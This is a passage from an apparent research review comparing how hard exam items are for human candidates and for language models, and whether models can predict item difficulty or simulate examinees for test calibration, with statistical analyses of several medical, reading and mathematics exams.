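Researchers can also measure difficulty with a single model. Its right and wrong answers only sort the questions into two groups, but the probability it assigns to the right option gives a finer scale. Säuberli and colleagues obtained these probabilities from the model's scores for the letters A to D. Because models are sensitive to the order of the options, they asked each question four times, with each option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results.

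A model's probabilities usually track human difficulty better than its right and wrong answers do. On the PANCE items, Xiong and colleagues found that human difficulty had a correlation of 0.39 with the best model's probabilities and 0.27 with the best model's right and wrong answers. The largest models did not always do best. On USMLE, the strongest probability-based results, correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, came from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters.

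### Four Spanish exams

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) compared models with candidates on the January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The 12 configurations tested were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with a neutral and an expert prompt. Each configuration was run once on the exams. Complete results for both candidates and configurations were available for 828 items.

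| Exam | Items | Human facility | Machine facility | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation is 0.34 to 0.45. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 items (80.7%) correctly, and all 12 missed the same ten. The correlation tends to be lower on exams where the models came closer to a perfect score, which suggests a ceiling effect.

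Spain admitted 34,553 candidates to that year's specialty exams. The study doesn't break this total down by profession, but *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* reports that 15,114 people were admitted to the medical exam held in January 2025 and 13,711 sat it. Samples this large would make the sampling error in human facility very small. Candidates lose marks for wrong answers and may leave questions blank, so García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated facility only from those who answered. On the three exams where they could compare both methods, counting blanks as wrong made almost no difference (0.360 instead of 0.357).

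To check whether the ceiling alone could explain the result, they simulated configurations that differ from people only in being stronger. They set each item's difficulty from its human facility and gave all 12 configurations the same advantage in ability, about 2.5 logits, to reproduce the average machine facility. If 30% of candidates get an item right, each simulated configuration has an 84% chance of getting it right, and there is a 12% chance that all 12 do.

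The correlation averaged 0.63 across these simulations and fell between 0.59 and 0.66 in 95% of them, well above the observed 0.40. The simulations also produced about 51 items that all 12 configurations but fewer than half of candidates answered correctly, compared with 147 in the real exams. García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that the models differ from people in more than strength, although they note that the simulation doesn't rule out every explanation based on a single scale.

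### How ceilings and noise lower the correlation

The simulation treats the 12 configurations as separate respondents, but they come from only four models, and six of them are GPT-5.2 with different settings. Different settings of the same model will often miss the same items, so the panel contains less information than 12 separate respondents would. The next table gives approximate predictions for fewer respondents under the same one-scale model, assuming that human facility varies as it does in the Spanish exams and that respondents average 93% correct.

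| Separate respondents | Expected rank correlation | Items that all answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 87% |

The observed values, 0.40 and 80.7%, are close to those for three respondents. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.32 for only the best configuration from each of the two companies. The one-scale model predicts about 0.29 for two separate respondents who each get about 95% right. The gap between 0.63 and 0.40 may therefore come largely from counting near-copies as separate respondents, so it is weak evidence that people and models find different items hard.

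Random error lowers correlations in a predictable way, which psychometricians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If human facility has a reliability of 0.98 and machine facility 0.50, the square root of their product is 0.70. A true correlation of 0.57 is multiplied by this number and appears as 0.40.

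A human reliability of 0.98 is realistic, because the standard deviation of human facility across the Spanish items is about 23 percentage points, so about 160 answers per item would be enough. The reliability of machine facility is harder to determine. García-Hidalgo and colleagues assumed 0.93, which raised the ordinary (Pearson) correlation only from 0.42 to 0.45. They also tried values from 0.80 to 0.95.

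Such high reliabilities are reasonable for measuring how hard the items are for these particular configurations. For AI systems in general, the reliability must be lower, because another set of models would miss different items. Under the one-scale model, even 12 separate respondents who average 93% would give a reliability of only about 0.5, because whether an item gets 11 or 12 correct answers is largely luck. With three respondents, the reliability would be about 0.2, and the corrected rank correlation would be almost 0.9. The corrected value therefore depends mostly on how many separate respondents the panel is equivalent to.

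This formula corrects only for random error, so it cannot recover differences between items that every model answers correctly. Leaving these items out doesn't solve the problem, because that removes most of the items that people find easy. On the 150 Spanish items with both right and wrong machine answers, the rank correlation fell to 0.28.

Differences in discrimination can also change which items are harder for average and strong respondents. Consider one item with a = 2 and b = 0.5 and another with a = 0.5 and b = −1, neither with guessing. An average candidate (θ = 0) has a 27% chance of answering the first correctly and a 62% chance on the second. At θ = 3, the chances are 99% and 88%, so the item that was harder for the average candidate is now easier. The same reversal would occur with strong human candidates, so a fair test would compare strong models with them, which requires each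 person's answers. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had only totals for each option, and the variants of their simulation gave all items the same discrimination.

Other studies deal with only part of this problem. Li and colleagues report how many items nearly all models solve but don't correct their correlations. Säuberli and colleagues avoid some of the ceiling effect by using probabilities, and check the human data separately.

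### Items that are hard for only one group

Li and colleagues gave four sets of questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. For each set, they calculated the share of questions that more than 90% of the models (at least 19 of the 21) solved. They also calculated this share for the third of questions that people found hardest, and called it the "savant rate". Their "brittleness rate" is the share of questions in the third that people found easiest that fewer than half of the models solved.

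| Questions | Correlation with human difficulty | All items: solved by nearly all models | Hardest third for people: solved by nearly all models | Easiest third for people: failed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

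Human difficulty made little difference on USMLE, where nearly all models solved 70% of the hardest third of items and about 78% of the rest. It mattered more on the other tests. In the Cambridge set, nearly all models solved 22% of the hardest third and about 42% of the rest. The SAT figures are less precise because the difficulty labels have only three levels.

The USMLE result needs caution because the models' scores are odd. OpenAI's o4-mini got 78% of these questions right, less than the much smaller Phi3 (84%) and Llama 3.1 8B (89%), although it beat both by a wide margin on the other three tests. Llama 2 7B got 71% on USMLE but only 40% on the Cambridge questions. A fault in how the researchers presented or marked the USMLE questions could produce these scores and would also lower the correlation.

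*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), a much larger medical study, found a higher correlation. It used questions and student results supplied by the institute that sets the exams, covering 24 exams from 2019 to 2024 and 119,878 sittings. On items without images, the rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for 13 models was 0.32 for the exam students take after their second year (3,227 items) and 0.33 for the one they take after their fifth (3,244 items).

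Cirkel and colleagues called an item "human-hard" if at most 30% of students answered it correctly, and "model-hard" if at least two models from a leading group missed it.

| Exam | Human-hard items | Model-hard items | Items in both groups | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After second year | 128 | 93 | 12 | 4 |
| After fifth year | 197 | 323 | 40 | 20 |

The overlap between the items that are hard for students and those that are hard for models is two to three times what chance would produce, but most items that are hard for one group are not hard for the other. On the items that were hard for models, students averaged 56% in the earlier exam and 63% in the later one, compared with 71% and 75% on all the text items. If the models differed from students only in having higher ability on the same scale, and all items discriminated equally well, students should average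 below 50% on the items that leading models miss. The students' averages above 50% are better evidence of a real difference than the Spanish correlation is. However, some of these items may discriminate poorly among students, in which case strong students would also miss them.

Items that people find easy and most models fail are rare in recent results. In the Spanish exams, no item had a human facility of 80% or more and a machine facility below 50%. This doesn't show that machines and people share a scale, because García-Hidalgo and colleagues' simulation also produced no such items. When models get 93% right overall, few items of any kind have a machine facility below 50%.

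### How confident a single model is

Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on NAEP and Cambridge items. They adjusted each model's overall confidence to match the distribution of human answers as closely as possible. They made this adjustment on the same items they used for evaluation, so their results are a best case.

Facility correlated most strongly with the probability models assigned to the right option on Cambridge texts at level B1, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On NAEP, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and in grade 8 history, and they varied greatly between grades. Model size had no clear effect.

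In a second analysis, Säuberli and colleagues used the NAEP item parameters to calculate an average student's chance of answering each item correctly. For each NAEP scale, they compared these values with the models' probabilities for the right answers. In grade 4 history, some correlations were significantly negative, meaning the models tended to be more confident in the right answer on items that students found harder.

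A few of these results could be due to chance, because each scale has relatively few items and about 5% of tests are significant even when there is no real relationship. The models' probabilities also correlated much more with each other than with human facility, so negative correlations in several models are not independent confirmations. One unusual set of items could affect many models at once.

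Noise in the human data cannot explain the low correlations. The share of students who answered correctly correlated at almost 1.0 with the chances of a correct answer calculated from the item parameters, so the labels were precise enough to show a strong relationship if there had been one.

### Choosing the same wrong answers

Two respondents can miss the same item for different reasons. To look for shared misunderstandings, researchers compare which wrong options people and models choose.

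The 12 configurations in the Spanish study made 672 errors. In 63.7% of them, the configuration chose the wrong option that was most popular with candidates. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given a share of 33%. García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated that if the configurations had chosen wrong options in the same proportions as candidates, the share would have been 64.9%, close to the observed share.

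So when these models made a mistake, they were about as likely as a mistaken candidate to choose the most tempting wrong answer, but they made such mistakes far less often. On the 147 items where the most common answer among candidates was wrong, candidates averaged 24% and the models 80%. The models averaged 96% on the remaining items. The comparison of wrong options has a margin of error of about three percentage points in either direction, which is too narrow because it treats repeated errors on the same item as independent.

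Säuberli and colleagues found less agreement. They compared the models with a rule that gives the right option the same probability on every item and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models matched the human answers significantly better than this rule, and only on the B1 texts. The Spanish comparison covers only errors, but their analysis also includes items that a model answers correctly. On those items, the model may assign almost no probability to a wrong option that misleads many students.

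*Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), an older study of ENEM, reached a similar conclusion. It compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Brazilian model MariTalk with candidates from different social backgrounds. The models' answers looked more like those of richer candidates, but mainly because richer candidates get more items right. No group's answers closely matched the models'. The models did worst in mathematics and natural sciences, but their answers were closest to people's in those subjects because the models spread their probability over more options.

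### When the difficulty is only a rating

Some papers compare models' performance with estimates of how hard each item is, without testing the items on people. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models 2,000 problems from the mathematics dataset DeepMath. The problems have difficulty ratings based on a standard from Art of Problem Solving, a US organisation for competition mathematics. The rank correlation between these ratings and the models' error rate was 0.34.

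This figure looks like the German and Spanish results, but it combines two possible gaps, one between the ratings and how people perform, and one between how people and models perform. For example, if the ratings correlate at 0.6 with human difficulty, and human difficulty correlates at 0.57 with machine difficulty, the ratings would correlate with machine difficulty at about 0.34, provided nothing else connects them. Without cohort data, nobody can tell how large each gap is.

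Li, Xu and colleagues also averaged the models' accuracy at each difficulty level. Accuracy and level correlated at −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell with each step up in difficulty. Averaging over many problems removes most of the random error, so −0.52 is a weak correlation unless some levels contain very few problems.

Ratings can agree with cohort results, at least on average. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compares expert labels for NAEP mathematics problems with students' results. At every grade level, students did best on the problems labelled easy and worst on those labelled hard. These averages show that the labels are informative, but not that they rank individual problems correctly.

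In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text transformations. Their method of measuring difficulty falls between ratings and cohort data. For most tasks, they took a measurable feature, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and used a study of people's expectations to convert it to the percentage of people expected to fail, on a scale from 0 to 100.

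Zhou and colleagues found that models made more errors on tasks that people expected to be harder, but also made errors on the easiest tasks. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly at medium and high difficulty, with little gain on easy tasks. Li and colleagues found almost no easy items that most models fail. The two findings are compatible, because a model can make occasional mistakes on easy items that most other models solve. The models Zhou and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

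### Possible causes of the differences

Images are the best-supported explanation for why difficulty differs between people and models. On the earlier German exam, students averaged 71.2% on text items and 64.3% on items with images. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99.6% to 97.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 99.3% to 82.5%. Percentages are hard to compare near a ceiling, but on the logit scale the drop is roughly 0.3 for students, 2.0 for Gemini and 3.3 for Claude. These drops should be about equal if the models differed from students only in overall ability. The items with images were different questions from the text items, so other differences between them may contribute. Images cannot explain the German correlations of 0.32 and 0.33, which include only text items.

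In the Spanish study, some errors on image questions result from how the researchers gave the test. The models received the images for the medical exam but not for the nursing and pharmacy exams, although human candidates saw them. The models' accuracy was 71% on the 24 items with missing images and 95% on the other items in those two exams. These 24 items account for about one in eight of all the models' errors.

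García-Hidalgo and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on superficial clues. Always choosing the longest option gets 34.6% of the Spanish questions right, well above the 25% from random guessing. But after adjusting for how easy the questions were for people, the researchers found that the models were not clearly more accurate on questions whose answers could be guessed from such clues. These clues may still have a small effect, and the models may rely on other kinds.

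The type of task may affect whether an item is hard for students, models or both, but the evidence is only exploratory. Cirkel and colleagues asked five of their models to describe samples of items that were hard only for students or only for models, without telling them how the samples had been chosen. For the earlier exam, the models described the items hard only for models as matching a described situation to the right concept or term, often in psychology or social medicine, and those hard only for students as explaining mechanisms in the basic sciences. For the later exam, the items hard only for models often asked for the appropriate next step in a clinical situation. A controlled test would have to vary the task while keeping the medical topic the same.

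Hard questions could be easy for a model that has already seen them in training. García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not test for this. Access to the German dataset is restricted, which lowers the risk, but earlier studies obtained questions from the same exams through educational platforms, so some may have reached the training data.

Rare facts are a plausible cause of the differences between people and models, but none of these studies isolates their effect. A student who never learned an obscure drug interaction will probably miss a question about it, while a model may have read about it many times. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may resemble people less in recalling facts than in reading, which would fit their weaker results in history and economics. But those subjects also have more items with images, which the models received only as text descriptions. Researchers could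 separate the two explanations by writing questions of the same form about facts that differ in how often they appear in training text.

It is also conjecture that reading load explains why people and models find different questions hard. People with limited time may lose marks on long passages, whereas a model can process the whole passage at once. If this were a major cause, people and models should agree least on reading tests, yet Säuberli and colleagues found some of their highest correlations on those tests.

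Fatigue could make questions late in an exam harder for people but not for a model that receives each question separately. ENEM data could help test this, because the exam's booklets contain mostly the same questions in different orders and INEP publishes the candidates' answers. Researchers could estimate how much a question's position adds to its difficulty, remove that effect, and check whether difficulty for people then matches difficulty for models more closely.

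## Can AI systems predict or reproduce human calibration?

AI systems could help a testing body before anyone has taken a new item, either by estimating how hard people will find it or by simulating many different examinees' answers to provide data for calibration. Researchers compare both kinds of output with difficulty measured on people. AI systems currently rank items by human difficulty moderately well, but their estimates are far less precise than those from a small field test.

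### Predicting difficulty from the text

In the 2024 competition on retired USMLE items, teams could train their programs on 466 items with known difficulty and had to predict the difficulty of 201 others. Seventeen teams submitted 43 sets of predictions. According to Xiong and colleagues, the best set had a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.299 on NBME's difficulty scale, compared with 0.311 for a baseline that predicted the mean for every item. The best set's average squared error was only about 8% lower than the baseline's, and 15 of the 43 sets beat the baseline.

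A shortage of training data explains at most part of this. Ha, Yaneva and colleagues (2019), whose work Xiong and colleagues describe, had 12,038 USMLE items but reached a correlation of only 0.32. They attributed this to the rules for writing the items, which forbid padding, misleading details and clues in the wording. These rules improve the questions but remove many of the visible differences that a program could use to predict difficulty.

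### Turning comparisons into a scale

Xiong and colleagues had more success by asking language models which of two items fewer examinees would answer correctly. The models saw both items with their correct answers. The researchers paired each item with at least 40 others, which covered 13,520 of the 222,111 possible USMLE pairs, and asked about each pair in both orders. If the model picked the same item as harder both times, that item got a win; otherwise, each item got half a win.

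The Bradley–Terry model converts these wins into a score s for each item:

P(model picks A as harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the examinee. Suppose a model picks an item as harder in 30 of 40 comparisons. If the 40 other items all have a score of 0, the item's score is ln(30/10), or 1.10. If they all have a score of 1, its score is 2.10, because the model picked it just as often over harder items. In practice, the program estimates all the scores together.

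The unit of this scale depends on how consistently the model chooses, so the scores are not b values. Xiong and colleagues converted the scores to b values using items with known human difficulty.

Comparisons usually worked better than asking the same model to rate each item from 0 to 100. The table gives rank correlations with human difficulty on the training items for four of the six models:

| Model | USMLE, ratings | USMLE, comparisons | PANCE, ratings | PANCE, comparisons |
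|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

A likely reason is that rating an item requires the model to estimate how difficulty is spread across the whole set for a particular group of examinees, while comparing two items requires only estimating which is harder.

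More comparisons did little to improve the ranking. With ten per item, Gemma 4 already reached a correlation of 0.41 on USMLE. It judged 64% of the individual pairs correctly, about the share that a correlation of 0.42 implies, so combining the comparisons added almost nothing. If the errors had been independent, 40 comparisons per item would have averaged most of them out and raised the correlation above 0.8. Gemma 4's judgments of what examinees find hard instead seem stable but partly wrong. Gemma 3 is a more extreme case, as it gave the same answer in both orders for 81% of USMLE pairs but was right only 56% of the time.

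Xiong and colleagues then combined the comparisons with simple features, such as question length, and with signals from models that answered the items. On held-out items, the best combinations reached 0.447 on USMLE and 0.494 on PANCE, where the combination also included the model's ratings. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.33–0.55 and 0.37–0.61). Comparisons and simple features alone reached 0.425 and 0.450, and the differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 did about as well (0.443 and 0.488) with a single rating per item and no training on known difficulties.

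Some models may have been trained on the USMLE items and their difficulties, which have been available to researchers since 2024. But leakage probably doesn't explain most of the success, because the result was similar on PANCE, whose difficulties are not public. On USMLE, the best ranking had a squared error about 19% lower than predicting the mean, compared with 8% lower for the competition winner.

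### The right order at the wrong level

A model can rank items well by difficulty and still misjudge how hard they are. If five items have human difficulties of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a model predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the rank correlation is 1 even though every prediction is two points too low. A program that predicts 7 for every item has a smaller average error but doesn't rank the items.

Brant and colleagues found both patterns on the 1,031 ENEM items. The table shows some of their ten models, each with the prompt that the researchers considered best for it:

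| Model | Root-mean-square error (scale of 1 to 10) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.97 | 0.37 |
| o3 | 2.25 | 0.31 |
| Phi-4 | 1.47 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| Predicting the mean | 1.19 | 0.00 |

None of the ten models predicted difficulty with less error than using the mean difficulty for every question. All of them underestimated difficulty on average, o3 by about three points (two standard deviations of ability), GPT-4o by 1.8, and most others by about one.

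The squared error has separate parts for the level, the spread and the order of the predictions:

mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of standard deviations) × (1 − r)

Here r is the ordinary correlation. Adding a constant to every prediction changes only the first part. When Brant and colleagues corrected o3 this way, its average error across prompts fell from 3.53 to 1.80, while its rank correlation stayed the same.

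The remaining error is still above 1.19 because the predictions are too spread out given how weakly they correlate with the human-calibrated values. Even with the right average, predictions with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.37 would have an error of about 1.53. Shrinking them towards the mean would lower the error to about 1.11 at best, only 7% better than predicting the mean.

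Part of the underestimation may come from the scale. Brant and colleagues mapped b = −3 to 1 and b = 3 to 10, but a prompt that only asks for a number from 1 to 10 doesn't give the model this mapping. A prompt with two labelled examples and an instruction to act as an education specialist had the lowest average error in three of the four subjects. The models' own ability may also contribute, since a model may rate an item it solves easily as easy for everyone.

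The models also adjusted poorly to different groups of students. Brant and colleagues added "students in" and the name of one of seven countries to the prompt for four models, but the average ratings differed between countries by only about 0.35 points. Only Llama 3.2's ratings had a statistically significant relationship with the countries' PISA reading ranks, and it was apparently in the wrong direction. If rank 1 means the best readers, the model rated the same items as easier for students in lower-scoring countries.

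### Errors that models share

Li and colleagues asked 21 models to rate the items in their four question sets and found an average rank correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. They conclude that larger and more capable models aren't reliably better judges, but the pattern differs by exam:

| Model | USMLE | Cambridge reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
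| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

On USMLE, each newer OpenAI model in the table did better than the one before. The result of 0.443 that Xiong and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5 continues the trend, although they used a different prompt and only the 201 test items. On the other exams, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1.

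GPT-5's low scores may partly reflect coarse ratings. Li and colleagues found that advanced models' ratings bunched towards the easy end, and on the SAT a model could only answer easy, medium or hard. The researchers also asked each model to rate the items as a weak, an average and a strong student. None of these roles helped reliably, but averaging the three ratings with the one given without a role raised GPT-5's mean correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Averaging reduces ties and random error, so this improvement isn't evidence that GPT-5 could predict which items weak students find hard.

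Averaging ratings from different models helps only to a limited extent because the models make similar mistakes. If two models each correlate at 0.4 with human difficulty and their errors are independent, their ratings should correlate with each other at only 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Li and colleagues found that models generally agree with each other more than with people, which suggests that they share errors that averaging cannot remove. If models correlate at 0.4 with human difficulty and at 0.6 with each other, their average rating cannot correlate with human difficulty above 0.4/√0.6, or about 0.52, however many models are included.

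In SAT mathematics, averaging the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker models then lowered it. On the USMLE, adding models reduced the correlation from the start. The gain in mathematics is a best case, because Li and colleagues ranked the models by their results on the same items.

Li and colleagues also report that models' difficulty ratings barely predict their own mistakes, which they interpret as a lack of self-knowledge. When an item that a model missed was paired at random with one it got right, the model had rated the missed item as harder about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the models saw the correct answer when they rated an item, and the prompt did not ask whether they would get it right. Since people and models often find different items hard, even a model that judged human difficulty perfectly might do little better on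 this measure.

### Asking a model to answer like a student

A simulated examinee is an AI system whose answers are meant to stand in for a person's. A testing body needs many of them, with different abilities.

The simplest method is to describe a student in the prompt. Li and colleagues told models that they were, for example, "a weak student with low-level math proficiency" and asked them to solve test items. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy in SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the USMLE rose from 95.2% to 96.0% when it was told it was a weak student.

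These short prompts did not describe what a weak student gets wrong or ask for realistic mistakes. A fuller description may work better. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Take Out Your Calculators*, which simulated students at NAEP's four achievement levels in the same proportions as in the population. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with the real difficulties at 0.75 to 0.82 on NAEP mathematics items. This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who used other exams and much vaguer roles.

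Researchers can also use a group of models with different strengths instead of asking models to act as students. Park, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with questions from a database course, and Xiong and colleagues report that the resulting difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.348 with difficulty for real students. Li and colleagues point out that the method still needs some human data, because it uses students' answers to match the models to ability levels.

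*Leveraging LLM Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2025) examines algebra items. Zhou and colleagues report that difficulties based on GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human values but a root-mean-square error of 1.90. The human difficulties ranged only from about −2 to 2, and if they were evenly spread, predicting the mean for every item would give an error of only about 1.15. The models' abilities also varied less than people's. According to Brant and colleagues, Liu, Bhandari and Pardos came closer to the human spread by combining different models.

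### Answers from skill profiles

Zhou and colleagues gave models a more specific description of each simulated examinee. They used 15 fraction-subtraction items that 536 middle-school students had answered, and a list of five skills that the items require, such as borrowing from a whole number. Each simulated examinee had or lacked each skill, which makes 32 possible profiles. The prompt described the profile in words, and the model answered all 15 items.

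The researchers tested eight model configurations, each with 536 simulated examinees per condition. In one condition, the prompt contained no profile. In another, all 32 profiles were equally likely. In the last, the profiles were as common as Zhou and colleagues estimated them to be among the real students. The table gives the rank correlation with human difficulty and, in brackets, the root-mean-square error in logits for five configurations:

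| Model | No profile | Equally likely profiles | Students' profile frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.24 (6.31) | 0.86 (1.30) | 0.90 (0.90) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.66 (3.96) | 0.83 (1.40) | 0.89 (0.73) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.08 (5.95) | 0.70 (1.07) | 0.75 (1.67) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 (4.46) | 0.74 (3.38) | 0.73 (3.50) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 (4.50) | 0.42 (4.56) | 0.48 (3.78) |

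Without profiles, 64% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated examinees answered every question correctly, and there were only five different patterns of right and wrong answers. With equally likely profiles, there were 133 patterns, compared with 267 among the real students. Profiles did not help every model. Qwen 3.5 27B scored only about as well as an average student even when the prompt said it had all five skills.

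These are the best results for simulated examinees in this group of studies, but they come from a favourable case. With only 15 items, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.6 to 0.95. The method reached 0.90 by using answers from the same 536 students whose results it was meant to predict, so a testing body could not get that figure for a new test without similar data. The student data date from 1990 and are widely available, so the models may have seen the items or analyses of them.

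The method also builds much of the difficulty into the profiles. If a model follows its instructions perfectly and all profiles are equally likely, an item that needs one skill has a facility of 50%, and one that needs three has a facility of 12.5%. Counting the skills each item needs might therefore produce a similar ranking without a language model, and a fair test of the simulation would compare it with that count. Fraction subtraction also divides into a few skills much more neatly than a subject like clinical medicine, where an examinee may know one drug interaction and not another.

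### Too little random variation

People don't answer consistently even when their ability stays the same. An examinee with a 70% chance of answering each of ten similar items correctly will usually miss a few. If a simulated examinee gets all ten right, its answers are too predictable, and calibrating items on such answers exaggerates the differences between them.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* measures this problem on a scale calibrated with responses from 6,245 Korean adults. The scale has 14 statements about digital skills, such as being able to send a file, and people rated how well each one described them, from "not at all" to "very much". The ratings are self-reports with no correct answers, so the results do not show how a model would imitate mistakes in an exam.

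The model gpt-oss-120b answered as 1,300 fictional people whose age, education, region and sex matched the population. On 12 of the 14 items, the infit mean square was between 0.45 and 0.68, so the answers had only about half to two-thirds of the random variation that the human calibration predicts. When the model answered again as the same people, its answers varied about a third as much as they should have.

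The model also rarely simulated people with low skills. Real respondents chose "not at all" for 21.5% of the statements about computers, compared with 0.2% for the model. Among real respondents aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86% chose it for all seven of these statements, but none of the simulated people did. Adding more background information helped little. When the description said that a person had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer statements, compared with 78% for real people in that situation.

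Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently the items in a test rank people, did not reveal these differences. It was about 0.94 for the simulated answers and 0.94–0.97 for the real ones. A test maker who relied on alpha might have removed the lowest answer option and added only harder items, although the real population also needed easier ones.

### Linking machine estimates to a human scale

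Machine answers, like those of any separate cohort, must be linked to the human scale, and a small human sample can provide the link. In *Question Difficulty Prediction Based on Virtual Test-Takers and Item Response Theory*, Uto, Tomikawa and Suzuki had people answer a set of questions and estimated their abilities with the Rasch model. They then had 72 question-answering programs of varying strength answer the same questions, and estimated the programs' abilities while keeping the human abilities fixed. This placed the programs on the human scale, so the researchers could use the programs' abilities and their answers to new questions to estimate the difficulty of those questions on the same scale.

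Suppose a group of programs has an average ability of 1 on the human scale, based on their answers to the shared questions. If half of these programs answer a new question correctly, its difficulty is 1. Without the shared questions, the analyst would set the programs' average ability to 0 and give the new question a difficulty of 0.

On reading questions, the predicted difficulties had a correlation of 0.59 with the human difficulty values, compared with 0.19 for BERT, an older language model that Uto and colleagues trained to predict difficulty from the text. On vocabulary questions, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.27. Only ten people answered the reading questions, about two per question, so the human difficulty values contain a lot of random error, which probably lowered the correlations. Each vocabulary test set had only five questions, too few to show that one method is better than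 the other.

This kind of link corrects the level of the difficulty estimates but not their order. If programs often fail a new question for a reason that doesn't affect people, its estimated difficulty on the human scale will still be too high.

In *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, Maeda (2024) trained 61 copies of a small language model on 396 English grammar items with known human difficulty. Each copy learned how likely students at one ability level were to choose each option. The copies then answered 70 new items, and Maeda calibrated these together with the old items, keeping the human parameters of the old items fixed.

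The estimated difficulties had a correlation of only 0.08 with the real ones. On 11 of the new items, weak simulated examinees did about as well as strong ones, or better. The estimated discrimination of these items was therefore near zero or negative. This makes the difficulty estimate, b, meaningless, because the program divides by the discrimination to calculate it. Without these items, the correlation was 0.59. The share of correct answers, which avoids the division, had a correlation of 0.49 on all 70 items.

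For comparison, Maeda simulated field tests in which 1,000 people answered each item according to its real parameters, which gave a correlation of 0.99. Real people would not follow the statistical model so exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The study used an old, small language model, and current models might do better with the same method.

### What the predictions are good enough for

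Predicted difficulty can help a testing body decide which new items to review first. With a correlation like the one on USMLE, if the testing body flagged the 100 items with the highest predicted difficulty out of 1,000, about 30 would be among the hardest 100, compared with 10 by chance. That is useful for prioritizing review or spreading easy and hard items across pretest forms, but about 70 of the flags would be wrong, so predictions alone are not enough to justify rejecting items. Brant and colleagues likewise recommend using language models for screening, followed by human review and a small pilot. Models that run on the testing body's own computers can screen items without exposing secret content.

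Xiong and colleagues also suggest using predictions as prior information when few people have answered an item. The benefit is small at present. Their best PANCE predictions had an error of about 1.0 logit, which makes a prediction about as informative as roughly five human answers to an item that around 70% of people answer correctly. Assuming average difficulty for every item gives an error of about 1.16 logits, which is already as informative as nearly four answers. The model's predictions therefore add about as much information as one more examinee.

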